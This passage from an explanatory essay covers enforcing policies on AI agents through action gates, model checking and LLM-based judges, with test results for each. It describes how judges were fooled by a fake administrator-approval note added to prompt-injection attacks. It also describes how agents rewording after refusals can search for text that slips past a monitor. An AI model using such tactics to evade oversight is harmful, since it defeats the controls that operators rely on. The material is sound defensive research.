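The proof uses a simple computer called a two-counter machine. Each of its instructions either adds 1 to a counter, or checks whether a counter is zero, subtracts 1 if it isn't, and chooses the next instruction accordingly. Such a machine can still carry out any computation, because one counter can encode the memory as a huge number while the other provides workspace for multiplying and dividing it. The halting problem is therefore undecidable for these machines too.

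Ray converts each machine into a rule. The rule stores the machine's current instruction and its two counters, and each agent action advances the machine by one instruction. The rule blocks an action only when the machine reaches its stop instruction. The rule can therefore block an action if and only if the machine eventually stops, so a program that could always predict whether a rule will ever block an action would solve the halting problem. The gate can still enforce the rule, because for each action it only has to carry out the next instruction and check whether to block.

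The theorem rules out a checker that works for every rule set in such a language, but many rule sets are still easy to analyse. Real counters have a maximum, so software could in principle list every state, although there may be too many to list in practice.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which software can always find the answer. Counters only go up, and rules compare them with fixed numbers, never with one another. These restrictions help in two ways:

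- **Values above a cap are equivalent.** With a cap of 100 emails, the checker needs only the values from 0 to 100 and one more for "over the cap". Since the count never falls, it doesn't matter how far over it is.
- **One example can represent all suppliers.** Suppose each supplier has its own spending cap. If some run breaks the cap for one supplier, the actions that involve that supplier break it by themselves. The checker can therefore study a single supplier instead of every combination of a thousand.

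The problem is then in PSPACE, which means the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules. The time can still grow exponentially, because a cap of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but has a million values below it.

The restricted language can express spending caps for each supplier, quotas, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes access. It can also express an hourly quota if a trusted clock labels each action with its hour, because each hour then has its own counter and nothing has to be reset. It can express the $8,000 spending cap but not the $2,000 floor, because refunds raise the balance and payments lower it.

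The ban on comparing counters is necessary for a similar reason. If one counter records additions and another records subtractions, their difference behaves like a counter that can fall, and checking whether the two are equal checks whether that difference is zero. The rule "Never make more payments than there are approvals" compares counters in this way. A better rule is "Pay an order only if that order has an approval", which needs only one yes-or-no fact for each order.

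### How sound rules can stop all work

Suppose the purchasing company adopts four rules:

1. Nobody may pay for an order before a buyer has approved it.
2. The buyer who approved an order may not pay for it.
3. Only the buyer who opened an order may pay for it.
4. A buyer may not open another order until it has paid for the current one.

Each rule is reasonable, and a gate can enforce all four. To check them together, we can list the states of a small version with two buyers. A buyer's current order is open, self-approved (by the buyer who opened it) or cross-approved (by the other buyer). An order can have only one approval, which nobody can withdraw. When a buyer pays, it opens its next order. The two orders have nine combinations of states, or six if it doesn't matter which buyer is which.

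| One buyer's order | The other's order | What the rules still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Either buyer can approve either order |
| Open | Cross-approved | Approve the open order, or pay for the other |
| Open | Self-approved | Approve the open order |
| Cross-approved | Cross-approved | Pay for either order |
| Cross-approved | Self-approved | Pay for the cross-approved order |
| Self-approved | Self-approved | Nothing |

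In the last row, rule 2 stops each buyer from paying for its own order, rule 3 from paying for the other buyer's, and rule 4 from opening a new one. The system can reach this state in just two steps, if each buyer approves its own order. No rule has been broken, so a test for violations would pass.

The problem also builds up gradually. A buyer that approves its own order gets stuck while the others continue, and purchasing stops once all six have approved their own orders.

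The company can fix this by forbidding buyers to approve orders they opened. Self-approved orders then disappear from the list, and every remaining state has a way forward. Rule 2 also becomes redundant, because the only buyer that may pay can never be the approver. The company might keep it in case somebody later relaxes rule 3. The company could instead fix the problem by letting buyers cancel orders.

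Checking rules one at a time doesn't find deadlocks between them. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules, each of which blocked the tool needed to satisfy the other, and their software loaded it without reporting a problem.

Rules that add or replace actions can also interfere with each other when their actions run in the wrong order. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Android. When a user leaves an app, one enforcer makes sure the app has released the media player, and another makes sure it has stopped playback. If the release comes first, the stop command fails because the player is no longer available. Giving one enforcer priority doesn't solve this, since both actions are necessary. The researchers combined models of the enforcers, the app and the phone's resources, then searched the combined model for deadlocks and policy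 violations. They checked 25 enforcers and found some that couldn't run together.

### A model with 273 states, and what it leaves out

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies the same method to an agent that plans, uses tools and learns. The model of the agent's actions, budget and obligations has 273 reachable states, and a program checks that five conditions, called invariants, hold in every one. The main invariant is that no tool call takes effect without a capability token, a single-use permission that the gate issues for one particular action. The others are that the agent stays within its budget, can't give itself write permission, deletes whatever it derived from a record it has to forget, and doesn't drop an obligation when obligations conflict.

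All five held. Soni then built five faulty models, and the program found a violation in each, along with the shortest sequence of steps leading to it. This precaution is useful because a checker with a bug might approve everything.

The result covers all 273 states but nothing outside the model:

- **Larger systems.** A fault may appear only with more agents or longer runs. The purchasing example has nine states with two buyers and 729 with six. Adding every whole-dollar balance from $2,000 to $10,000 raises that to about 5.8 million.
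- **Learned parts.** The model doesn't include the language model or the learned score that the gate uses to judge risk.
- **The real code.** A correct model doesn't prove that programmers built the same thing. To narrow this gap for the part that issues tokens, Soni replays recorded runs through a separate model with 291 states, and a run that the model rejects stops the release. This can catch differences only in behaviour that somebody has recorded.
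- **Continued work.** Invariants of this kind can all hold in a system that is stuck, so a search for deadlocks has to be a separate check.

Soni designed the system, the models and the tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. The paper also gives 273 as the number of states in a separate model of the agent's memory, so anyone who relies on the figure should run the published checker.

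### When different organisations set the rules

Letting any denial win works when one organisation writes all the rules, or when everyone who writes them is entitled to block an action. It can't settle a conflict between two duties. Suppose the company rents its mail agent from a vendor. The company requires emails containing confidential prices to be deleted after 30 days, but the vendor has to keep all emails for 90 days. On day 31, either keeping or deleting such an email breaks a rule. Software can find this conflict in advance, but only the two organisations can resolve it.

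Systems also need to record who imposed each restriction. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) attributes every restriction to either the data's owner or the agent's own level of rules. The owner's policy sets a ceiling, and the paper's tests check that this ceiling holds and that the result doesn't depend on the order of the rules.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that resolves some policy conflicts while the agent runs. Blocking policies take precedence over guidance. If a request matches several policies written in ordinary language, a language model chooses the most appropriate one and gives a reason. That may be adequate for guidance, but a hard limit shouldn't depend on a choice the model could make differently next time.

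Sometimes the organisations can't show one another all their rules. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) considers hospitals that share medical data. A rule that a researcher must prove a patient's consent before opening a cancer file reveals that the patient has cancer. Laws, members and data also change too often for every agent to have an up-to-date copy of all the rules.

In the framework of Esterhuyse and colleagues, the organisations agree on a small set of basic rules, which they rarely change. Individual agents issue further statements, such as a patient's consent, and send them only to those who need them. An agent that wants to act must gather enough statements to prove that the agreement permits the action. Anyone who receives the proof can check it and will reach the same answer. The researchers prove that if an action was permitted when it was taken, no later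 statement or agreement can change that verdict. An auditor therefore doesn't need to know about every message in the system. It also means that the company couldn't use a later statement to cancel a permission that a buyer had already proved and used.

### Changing rules during a run

The state produced under the old rules may violate a new rule. If the company raises its floor to $3,000 while the ledger holds $2,600, the gate can refuse further payments but can't restore the missing $400. If the company starts requiring approvals on a Monday, orders from the previous week will get stuck because they have no approval. Whoever changes a rule has to decide what happens to work already in progress.

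Several gates won't switch to new rules at the same moment. A safe approach is to apply the old and new rules together, blocking whatever either forbids, until every gate has confirmed the change. The log should record which version of the rules each decision used, because an auditor can't otherwise tell a violation from an action that was allowed at the time.

Soni's system can tighten its own rules automatically, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. This protects against an agent gradually removing its limits. Tightening the rules can still cause harm, as the deadlock shows, and an attacker who can trigger stricter rules may be able to halt the system. The company should therefore repeat the search for deadlocks after every change, including those that only add restrictions.

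### Testing the rules in operation

**Seeded violations** are forbidden actions that staff propose on purpose. For example, a test buyer could try to transfer $1 to an account that the company owns but has left off the approved list, so the company loses nothing if the gate fails. The tests should include values on both sides of each limit, such as one payment that would leave exactly $2,000 and one that would leave $1,999. They should also include permitted actions, to catch false blocks.

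The tests also need testing. *If Agents Were Angels* does this by breaking the logic that combines rules and checking whether any test fails. If somebody reverses the condition on the approved list and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule.

**Checks for uncovered routes** have to use records from outside the gate, since the gate's log can't show an action that bypassed it. The company can compare the ledger's debits with the transfers the gate allowed. Known bank fees will have no match, but any other unmatched debit points to an uncovered route like `run_code`. The same comparison works for the mail server and the email gateways.

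**Replay** applies a new rule to recorded runs to show which actions the rule would have blocked. Yu and colleagues used it to find a serious mistake in a rule extracted from a telecom policy. The policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. In recorded runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for the tool that reconnects a phone line, and it blocked none of that tool's 44 calls.

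As in the AgentLeak test, replay can't show how live agents would have reacted. It also covers only what was recorded, so if no supplier changed its bank details during those weeks, it can't test the rule on changed accounts.

### What zero violations show

Suppose a test produces no violations in *n* independent trials, and let *p* be the true probability of a violation in each. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

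*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a rule set shows no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than about 30. Palumbo and colleagues ran five trials of each rule set in their simplest test, and five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Even a low bound may not be reassuring if there are many attempts. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one violation in 100 attempts is 63%.

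The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Yu and colleagues report no successful attacks in 288 trials on a set of banking tasks, which would give a bound of 1%. But they ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attack goals twice. If only the nine goals count as independent trials, the bound is 28%. An attacker who studies the gate will also choose attacks that the test didn't include. And a trial doesn't test the gate if the agent never attempts the forbidden action, so Yu and colleagues checked that their agent had tried to make the attackers' payments.

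A guarantee by construction doesn't depend on the number of trials. If the gate allows a transfer only when the account is on the approved list, every transfer it allows goes to an approved account. The proof holds even for untested attacks, given complete mediation, faithful observation and code that does what the rule says. Tests are still needed to look for failures of those assumptions, and the arithmetic about the number of trials applies to those tests. Five successful trials are weak evidence about how an agent behaves, but one unmatched debit shows that the gate doesn't cover every route.

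The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. In the banking tests, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of the 288 trials, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

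## Rules that depend on judging meaning

A gate can guarantee a rule by construction only if software can test the rule's condition exactly. Suppose the purchasing company adds a rule that agents must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. The gate can check the recipient against a list, but no list contains every piece of text that counts as personal data. A phone number may belong to a person or to a switchboard, and "the buyer who was off sick last week" can identify someone without naming them.

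For this half of the rule, the gate needs a judge (a classifier or language model), so the guarantee in Ray's Theorem 1 holds only as long as the judge is right.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge can let a forbidden email through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block). Most judges return a score, and the gate blocks every email whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The table uses invented error rates to show how the threshold affects misses and false blocks among 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients, where ten of the emails contain personal data.

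| Block at a score of | Miss rate | False-block rate | Leaks expected | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 2% | 3 | 20 |
| 50 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 99 |
| 20 | 2% | 40% | 0.2 | 396 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 990 |

Because so few emails contain personal data, most blocks are mistakes even at moderate error rates. At a threshold of 50, the gate blocks 9 emails correctly and 99 by mistake.

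Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and these pairs of rates form a curve. Ray derives the curve from a theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. For each observation the gate might make, such as a score of 63, we divide its probability for a forbidden email by its probability for a permitted one. The best rule blocks the observations with the highest ratios first. Any other rule with the same miss rate blocks some observations with lower ratios instead, so it stops more permitted emails.

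A wrapper that uses only the judge's score therefore cannot beat the curve, whether it adds a second threshold, a random choice or a formula that rescales the score. A different judge that reads the email itself may do better, because the text contains more information than the score.

Extra context can make a judge more accurate, but only if the judge can use it. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and made two versions of each, with the same call and the same instruction behind it. The instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that received only the call could only guess which version was unauthorised. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters reached only 56%, because it gave both versions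 the same score in 108 of the 123 pairs.

### How misses accumulate

A miss rate that looks low for one email can be high for a whole run. Let β be the chance that the judge misses a violation, and suppose the agents make *H* independent attempts to break the rule. All the attempts fail with probability (1 − β)ᴴ, so the chance of at least one miss is:

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

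| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 160 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 63% |

*H* counts attempts across the whole system, so if each of the company's eight agents makes 20 attempts, the column for 160 applies. When only a share *q* of actions break the rule, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *q*β)ᴴ, with *H* now counting all actions.

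Limiting the number of attempts is often easier than improving the judge. To keep the chance of at least one miss over 20 attempts at 5%, the company would need a judge with a miss rate of about 0.26%. If the gate instead stops work on an order after three refusals, a judge with a 5% miss rate gives a 14% chance of a leak. The count has to include refusals to any helpers that the agents start, and false blocks will use up some of the three refusals.

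A judge's errors are rarely independent. Suppose the agents send the same email 20 times to a judge that has a 5% miss rate and always gives the same text the same score. There is a 5% chance that all 20 emails go out, and otherwise none do. The average number of misses is one, the same as with independent errors, but failures are less frequent and larger.

An agent that rewords its email after every refusal is more dangerous because it is in effect searching for text that the judge scores too low, so the miss rate rises during the run. In a multi-agent system, one agent can also pass a successful wording to the others. The formula would therefore understate the risk if it used the original miss rate.

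Correlated errors also limit the value of a second judge. Suppose two judges each have a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate, and the gate blocks an email if either objects. If their errors are independent, the miss rate falls to 0.25% and the false-block rate rises to 19%. If nothing is known about how their errors are related, Ray's bounds put the miss rate between 0 and 5% and the false-block rate between 10 and 20%. The miss rate stays at 5% if both judges miss the same emails, in which case the second judge prevents no additional leaks.

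### What 23 judges achieved

Ray tested 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier, on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The chance that a judge scored a random attacker's goal above a random user request ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't consistently better. The judges saw only the instruction, without the conversation or tool results, and some attackers' goals look harmless out of context. A gate that gives the judge more context might therefore get better results.

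Ray then calibrated each judge's threshold on the scores of known violations. For *n* violations and a target miss rate of δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down to a whole number. If the violations met in use resemble the known ones, the average miss rate stays within the target.

At the strictest target, 5%, calibration set the gate to block everything for all 23 judges. This was due more to a shortage of examples than to the quality of the judges. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, but each calibration used only about half of the 35 attacks. With 17 violations, (17 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so no score qualifies as a threshold. If the company wants at most a 5% risk over 20 attempts, Ray's method divides the target by 20, giving 0.25% per attempt, which needs 399 known violations.

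Looser targets gave usable thresholds, but at a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, blocked 78% of ordinary requests while missing 1% of attacks. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper limit on that estimate was 26.4%, so the data don't confirm that it met the target.

Calibration also assumes that nobody tries to fool the judge. Ray added a short note to each attack, claiming that an administrator had already approved it, and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in this test, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%.

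If such tampering raises the miss rate by at most η per attempt, the risk over *H* attempts is at most δ + *H*η. The company could compensate with a stricter threshold, but it would need to know η for the worst possible attack, and tests measure only the effect of attacks that somebody tried.

### Why logs of ungated runs can't predict a gated system

These tests scored fixed texts, so the judges' decisions had no effect on what came next. Ray also tested judges with a live agent, a 7-billion-parameter model working on AgentDojo tasks, with 949 episodes per condition.

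| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, largely because it blocked most calls. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge blocked 85% of the calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The improvement with the larger judge could be due to chance. Since the thresholds differed, the table doesn't show which model judges better. The agent was also weak under every condition.

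In a further 389 paired episodes, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. The larger judge prevented 29, and 22 succeeded only with the gate in place. Ray attributes the new attacks to the gate, because a refusal can change what an agent does next. The model's replies also varied somewhat between runs, so some of these cases may be noise.

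Ray proves that ungated logs can't be used to detect this effect. For example, two mail agents, A and B, might each send up to two emails. For both agents, the first email contains personal data 10% of the time, and if the first email goes out, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every email the same score, so the gate can avoid all misses only by always blocking the first email.

After that refusal, agent A always writes a harmless second email, while agent B's second email contains personal data half the time. The gate can allow A's second email but has to block B's. On average, it blocks 0.9 harmless emails per run for A and 1.4 for B. Without a gate, the two agents produce identical logs and scores, so the company cannot work out from those records how many harmless emails the gate would block. To find out, it has to run the same tasks with and without the gate and compare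 the results.

The gate can also use its earlier refusals as evidence. In another of Ray's models, the agent makes a second proposal after each refusal, and the judge gives all second proposals the same score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, but only 2% of the time if the first had a low score. To keep the risk at 5%, a gate that also used the first score had to block an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run. A gate that used only the current score and step had to block 0.86, and a gate with a single fixed threshold had to block 1.14. The purchasing company could apply a stricter threshold to an email that an agent has rewritten after a suspicious first version.

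### When an exact guard can exist

Two mathematical arguments from 2026 address whether better engineering could eliminate a judge's errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes that a policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, that the language model can produce any finite text, and that a guard is a program that always reaches a verdict on a prompt and its output. In the paper, a guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.

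Their main theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If such a program exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a text is forbidden. We try the model's prompts and random choices one after another until it produces the text, which must eventually happen because the model can produce any text. We then give the guard that prompt and text, and its verdict is the answer, so the search and the guard together form a program that decides the policy.

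If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors, because we could turn a guard with finitely many errors into one that makes none by adding a list of corrections. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Undecidable policies include blocking all false statements of arithmetic while allowing all true ones, and banning programs that would perform a harmful action when run.

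The theorem doesn't explain why a judge makes mistakes about personal data, because the company has no precise set of forbidden emails and the first premise therefore fails. If the company defined such a set and limited emails to 100,000 characters, the number of possible emails would be finite, and an exact guard would exist in principle as a list too long for anyone to write. The obstacles to an exact guard are the vagueness of "personal data" and the size of the list, not undecidability.

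The theorem also sets no lower bound on the average error. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard misses no forbidden texts and has a false-block rate as low as we like. It passes a long, finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly everything the model produces in practice, and blocks everything else. The proof doesn't show how to build such a guard. Attackers also don't follow the usual pattern of use. If 1% of uses are attacks, half of these get a forbidden text past the guard, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however low the average error is.

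A monitor checks each action as a program runs. For monitors, Amer and colleagues reach the same condition that Ray found for gates: software must be able to decide which finite traces are forbidden. If the violation is a named action, such as any call to `transfer`, an exact monitor is easy to build, provided it can observe and stop every action. But if the violation is delivering a text that an undecidable policy forbids, the monitor has to classify the text and faces the same limit as a guard.

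### What Vassilev's proof shows

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) claims more broadly that some prompts will evade any policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, presented the article as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a large number *n*, consider this statement:

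every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*

The statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less. If the checker could verify it for some prompt, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, then output that prompt. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*. It would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

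However, the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not about whether the policy forbids that prompt. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "transfer" covers infinitely many prompts, and the theorem applies to it, yet a simple text search enforces it without error. Amer and colleagues likewise show that an exact guard exists for any finite list of banned phrases. The unprovable statement therefore doesn't imply that some prompt evades the policy. The preprint's version for models with a limited input length has the same gap.

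Vassilev recommends that companies search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. The experiment with the false approval note supports it, since judges that had caught most attacks failed once a few words were added.

### Separating exact conditions from judged ones

Code can still control named actions exactly, so a company should let code decide as much of each rule as it can and use a judge only for the rest. The judged share may be small. *Lean4Agent* (2026) reports that code or external tools could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions it sorted in agents' workflows, leaving 158 for a model to judge.

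It can be difficult to separate the parts of a rule that code can check from the parts that need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" needs judgement. If the firm uses code to decide that too, the code may accept any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice the violations it misses.

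Rhodes asked four language models from three companies to sort 832 such conditions. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but poorly on regulations (kappa between 0.20 and 0.50). On rules written for AI agents, they all made the same mistake of leaving matters of judgement to code. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o assigned 71% to code and the most cautious model assigned 29%. Another language model supplied the correct answers for these rules, so the percentages are uncertain, but they are still a reason to doubt that models from different companies make independent errors.

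Rhodes therefore treats a unanimous vote only as a nomination. Software then writes the proposed check and tests it. The check must use only fields that the agent can't write, and its result must respond to changes in those fields but not to rewording of the record. If the agent can fill in a field called `customer_consent_logged`, for example, checking that field shows only that the agent filled it in. The gate by Yu and colleagues takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

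### Combining the two kinds of check

Once the company has separated the conditions, it has to decide which check prevails. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a mechanical rejection always override a model's approval, so that a model that has been fooled can't allow anything an exact rule forbids.

*HASTE* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks explicitly prohibited actions, then allows read-only and routine tools immediately, and sends everything else to a model for review. This saves time and avoids some false blocks, but the fast path depends only on which tool the agent calls. If somebody marked `send_email` as routine, emails would skip review whatever they contained. The published outline also blocks an action only when the model answers "UNSAFE", so an unusable answer would let the action through. A gate for email should require a clear "SAFE" instead.

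A judge may also be unsure or unavailable. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) includes a policy for a guard that returns "unknown". The agent must not treat this result as proof of either safety or risk, and may continue only after checking the user's original goal and the available tool formats. This policy leaves the decision to the agent, which is risky if someone has hijacked the agent. For payments and outside email, the gate should hold the action until a person decides.

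In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) describe a system with four verdicts, two of which express uncertainty: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. They tested it in simulations of medical evacuation and military logistics. Separate checks cover locations, the order and timing of actions, and the meaning of text, and the most serious result becomes the overall verdict. A check that relies on an uncertain estimate of meaning can report a presumed violation, but never a definite one. The operator can choose whether the system blocks presumed violations or refers them to a person.

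In one simulated attack, an agent tried to release a casualty's record that had no official marking. Only certain words in the text suggested that it contained personal data, so the system reported a presumed violation. By default, it referred the case to a person. The researchers counted the referral as a successful attack because the system hadn't refused the call. With the stricter setting, the system blocked all nine attacks in each of the two simulations and none of the nine harmless runs.

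Nine attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true success rate could still be as high as 30%. A larger set of 400 generated scenarios per simulation also produced no misses, but these were variations on the same attacks. The check on meaning used a fixed list of words, so an agent could evade it by rephrasing. The system can also slow down legitimate work. In a test with a small language model, it refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless run, although the agent could try other calls afterwards.

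### Rewriting the rule on personal data

The purchasing company can now replace "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" with a series of narrower conditions:

```
before send_email(recipient, body, attachments)
    recipient is approved                       -> no objection
    there is an attachment                      -> block
    body contains an exact value from the
      staff or customer records                 -> block
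    body is an approved template, filled with
      order numbers and dates only              -> no objection
    20 other emails have reached the
      judge today                               -> block
    judge's score reaches the threshold,
      or there is no valid score                -> ask a person
    otherwise                                   -> no objection
```

As with the veto on payments, the gate applies only the first line that matches. Only the line with the score depends on meaning. The others hold for every email, provided the gate covers both email gateways and the agents can't edit the lists, records or templates. However, the gate now also stops harmless attachments to unapproved recipients. The line on records catches only exact matches, so a phone number with different spacing goes on to the judge.

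For the judged line, the company has to state an error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend specifying which errors the policy tolerates, how often, under what pattern of use and against which attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. Ray adds that a judge's average ranking accuracy isn't enough, because the company needs both error rates at the threshold it will use. The company's statement might read:

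- **Misses:** none in 300 test emails containing personal data, so the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
- **False blocks:** 8% of 1,000 harmless test emails.
- **Pattern of use:** free-text emails that the company's own agents wrote with the gate switched on.
- **Attackers:** the test included no emails written to deceive the judge.
- **Review:** the data protection officer decides held emails and investigates reported leaks.

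The company can then calculate how many leaks to expect. Suppose 20 emails reach the judge every working day and one of them contains personal data. If the judge misses 1% of such emails, the company should expect 2.5 leaks in a year of 250 working days, with a 92% chance of at least one. If that is too many, a person could read all 20 emails, which would take about 40 minutes a day at two minutes each.

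## What rules on observed behaviour cannot reach

Even if the company had a judge that never made mistakes and a gate on every known route to the ledger and the mail servers, the gate's decisions could be based only on the proposed action, the recorded history and the recorded state. Four limits would remain, and each needs a different remedy.

| Limit | Example | Why the gate can't settle it | Partial remedy |
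|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A buyer pays a deposit to a supplier that it knows is closing | The same payment could have a good reason | Rules on the facts behind a good reason; evidence from inside the model |
| Outcomes composed of permitted actions | Two suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement | Each price is within the rules | Audits of the whole record; penalties |
| Effects outside the recorded state | A changed delivery date leads a supplier to book an expensive courier | The state has no entry for the courier | Outside measurements |
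| Influence through unrecorded channels | A buyer acts on a confidential price that it learned by an unlogged route | The record shows no connection | Fewer channels and fewer free choices |

### Why an action doesn't reveal its reason

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a single-author preprint from January, describes a gate that first translates each proposal into a standard form with fields for the actor, the operation, the resource and its parameters. For example, a sentence asking to deploy a payments service to production becomes the same record as two differently worded tool calls for the same job. The gate then gives the same verdict however an agent phrases its request, and an auditor can repeat the decision later.

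The translation discards the agent's explanation and reasoning. Let *I* be the original proposal, Canon the translation and *A* = Canon(*I*) the standard form. The gate's decision is a function of *A*, the policy *P* and the recorded state *S*. Fatmi's argument that the gate can't judge intent has four steps:

1. The decision depends only on *A*, *P* and *S*.
2. Proposals with different reasons can have the same *A*.
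3. Whether a reason is correct depends on goals and reasoning that *A* doesn't contain.
4. If two proposals have the same *A*, *P* and *S* but only one has a correct reason, the gate has to treat them alike, so no procedure that uses only these inputs can tell them apart.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Fatmi calls the problem undecidable, which misleadingly suggests that the obstacle is the lack of an algorithm. The obstacle is missing information, as in the observability condition, so more information might help where more computing power wouldn't.

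The first premise is a design choice, and how much it matters depends on what the state includes. In one of Fatmi's examples, the same email tool can send a single notification or one message of a mass mailing. Adding a count of recent emails to the state would separate many such cases. Provenance can also provide evidence about the reason for an action by showing whether the request came from the user or from a stranger's email. Each added fact leaves fewer proposals that look alike, but some will remain unless the state contains everything that a correct reason depends on.

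The main problem with adding the agent's reasoning to the gate's inputs is that the agent writes that text, which may not give its real reason. Fatmi rejects the idea because a model may reason differently each time, so the gate's decisions would no longer be repeatable. That objection goes too far, because the gate could store the reasoning text with the action, and a fixed procedure would return the same decision on the same text.

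The gate can stop many harmful plans even if its rules don't cover the agent's reasons, because those plans do harm only through actions that the gate also checks. If the mail agent reads a confidential quote in order to leak it, it still has to send the quote to someone, and the gate can stop that email.

The objection fails when the first action does all the harm. Suppose a buyer proposes a $5,000 deposit to an approved supplier. In one case, it expects the goods to arrive. In another, it has read on a news site that the supplier is about to close, but proposes the deposit anyway because its task is to place the order by Friday. The amount, account, approval and ledger balance are the same in both cases. Once the deposit is paid, the company can lose it without the buyer doing anything more, so there is no later action for the gate to stop.

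The reason matters here because the buyer knew something that the gate's state didn't include. The company can require a recent credit check before any deposit, which replaces a rule about reasons with a rule about a fact. This works well for anticipated risks, but it doesn't help when the agent has learned of a danger that nobody thought to add to the state.

### Effects that the state doesn't include

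A gate predicts the next values of only the quantities it tracks, so it can't enforce a rule on any other quantity unless the tracked ones determine it.

Suppose a buyer uses `write_record` to move a delivery from Friday to Tuesday. The supplier's software reads the change, books a courier and adds $300 to the next invoice. The gate checked only the date change, which was permitted. The company's ledger will show the charge once the invoice arrives, but if the supplier's staff also have to work through the weekend, none of the company's records will show that.

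Fatmi places such hidden side effects of tools outside Faramesh's scope. He also states that the standard form of an action may not match its real consequences. An audit log can therefore be complete, with every decision correct under the policy, and still omit the effect people care about.

The company can reduce this gap by listing the side effects of each tool and measuring them where possible. For deliveries, it could ask suppliers to quote any extra charge before a date changes. Running an action in a sandbox first, as Tether does, can reveal unexpected changes to local files, but not what a supplier's staff will do. A cap on the number of changes limits the total unrecorded harm only if the company knows the most harm one change can cause.

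### Influence that leaves no trace

Provenance rules depend on the record of who received what. If a buyer learns a confidential price through a route that nobody logged, FORGE has no link from the quote to the buyer's next email, so the email isn't labelled secret and the rule allows it.

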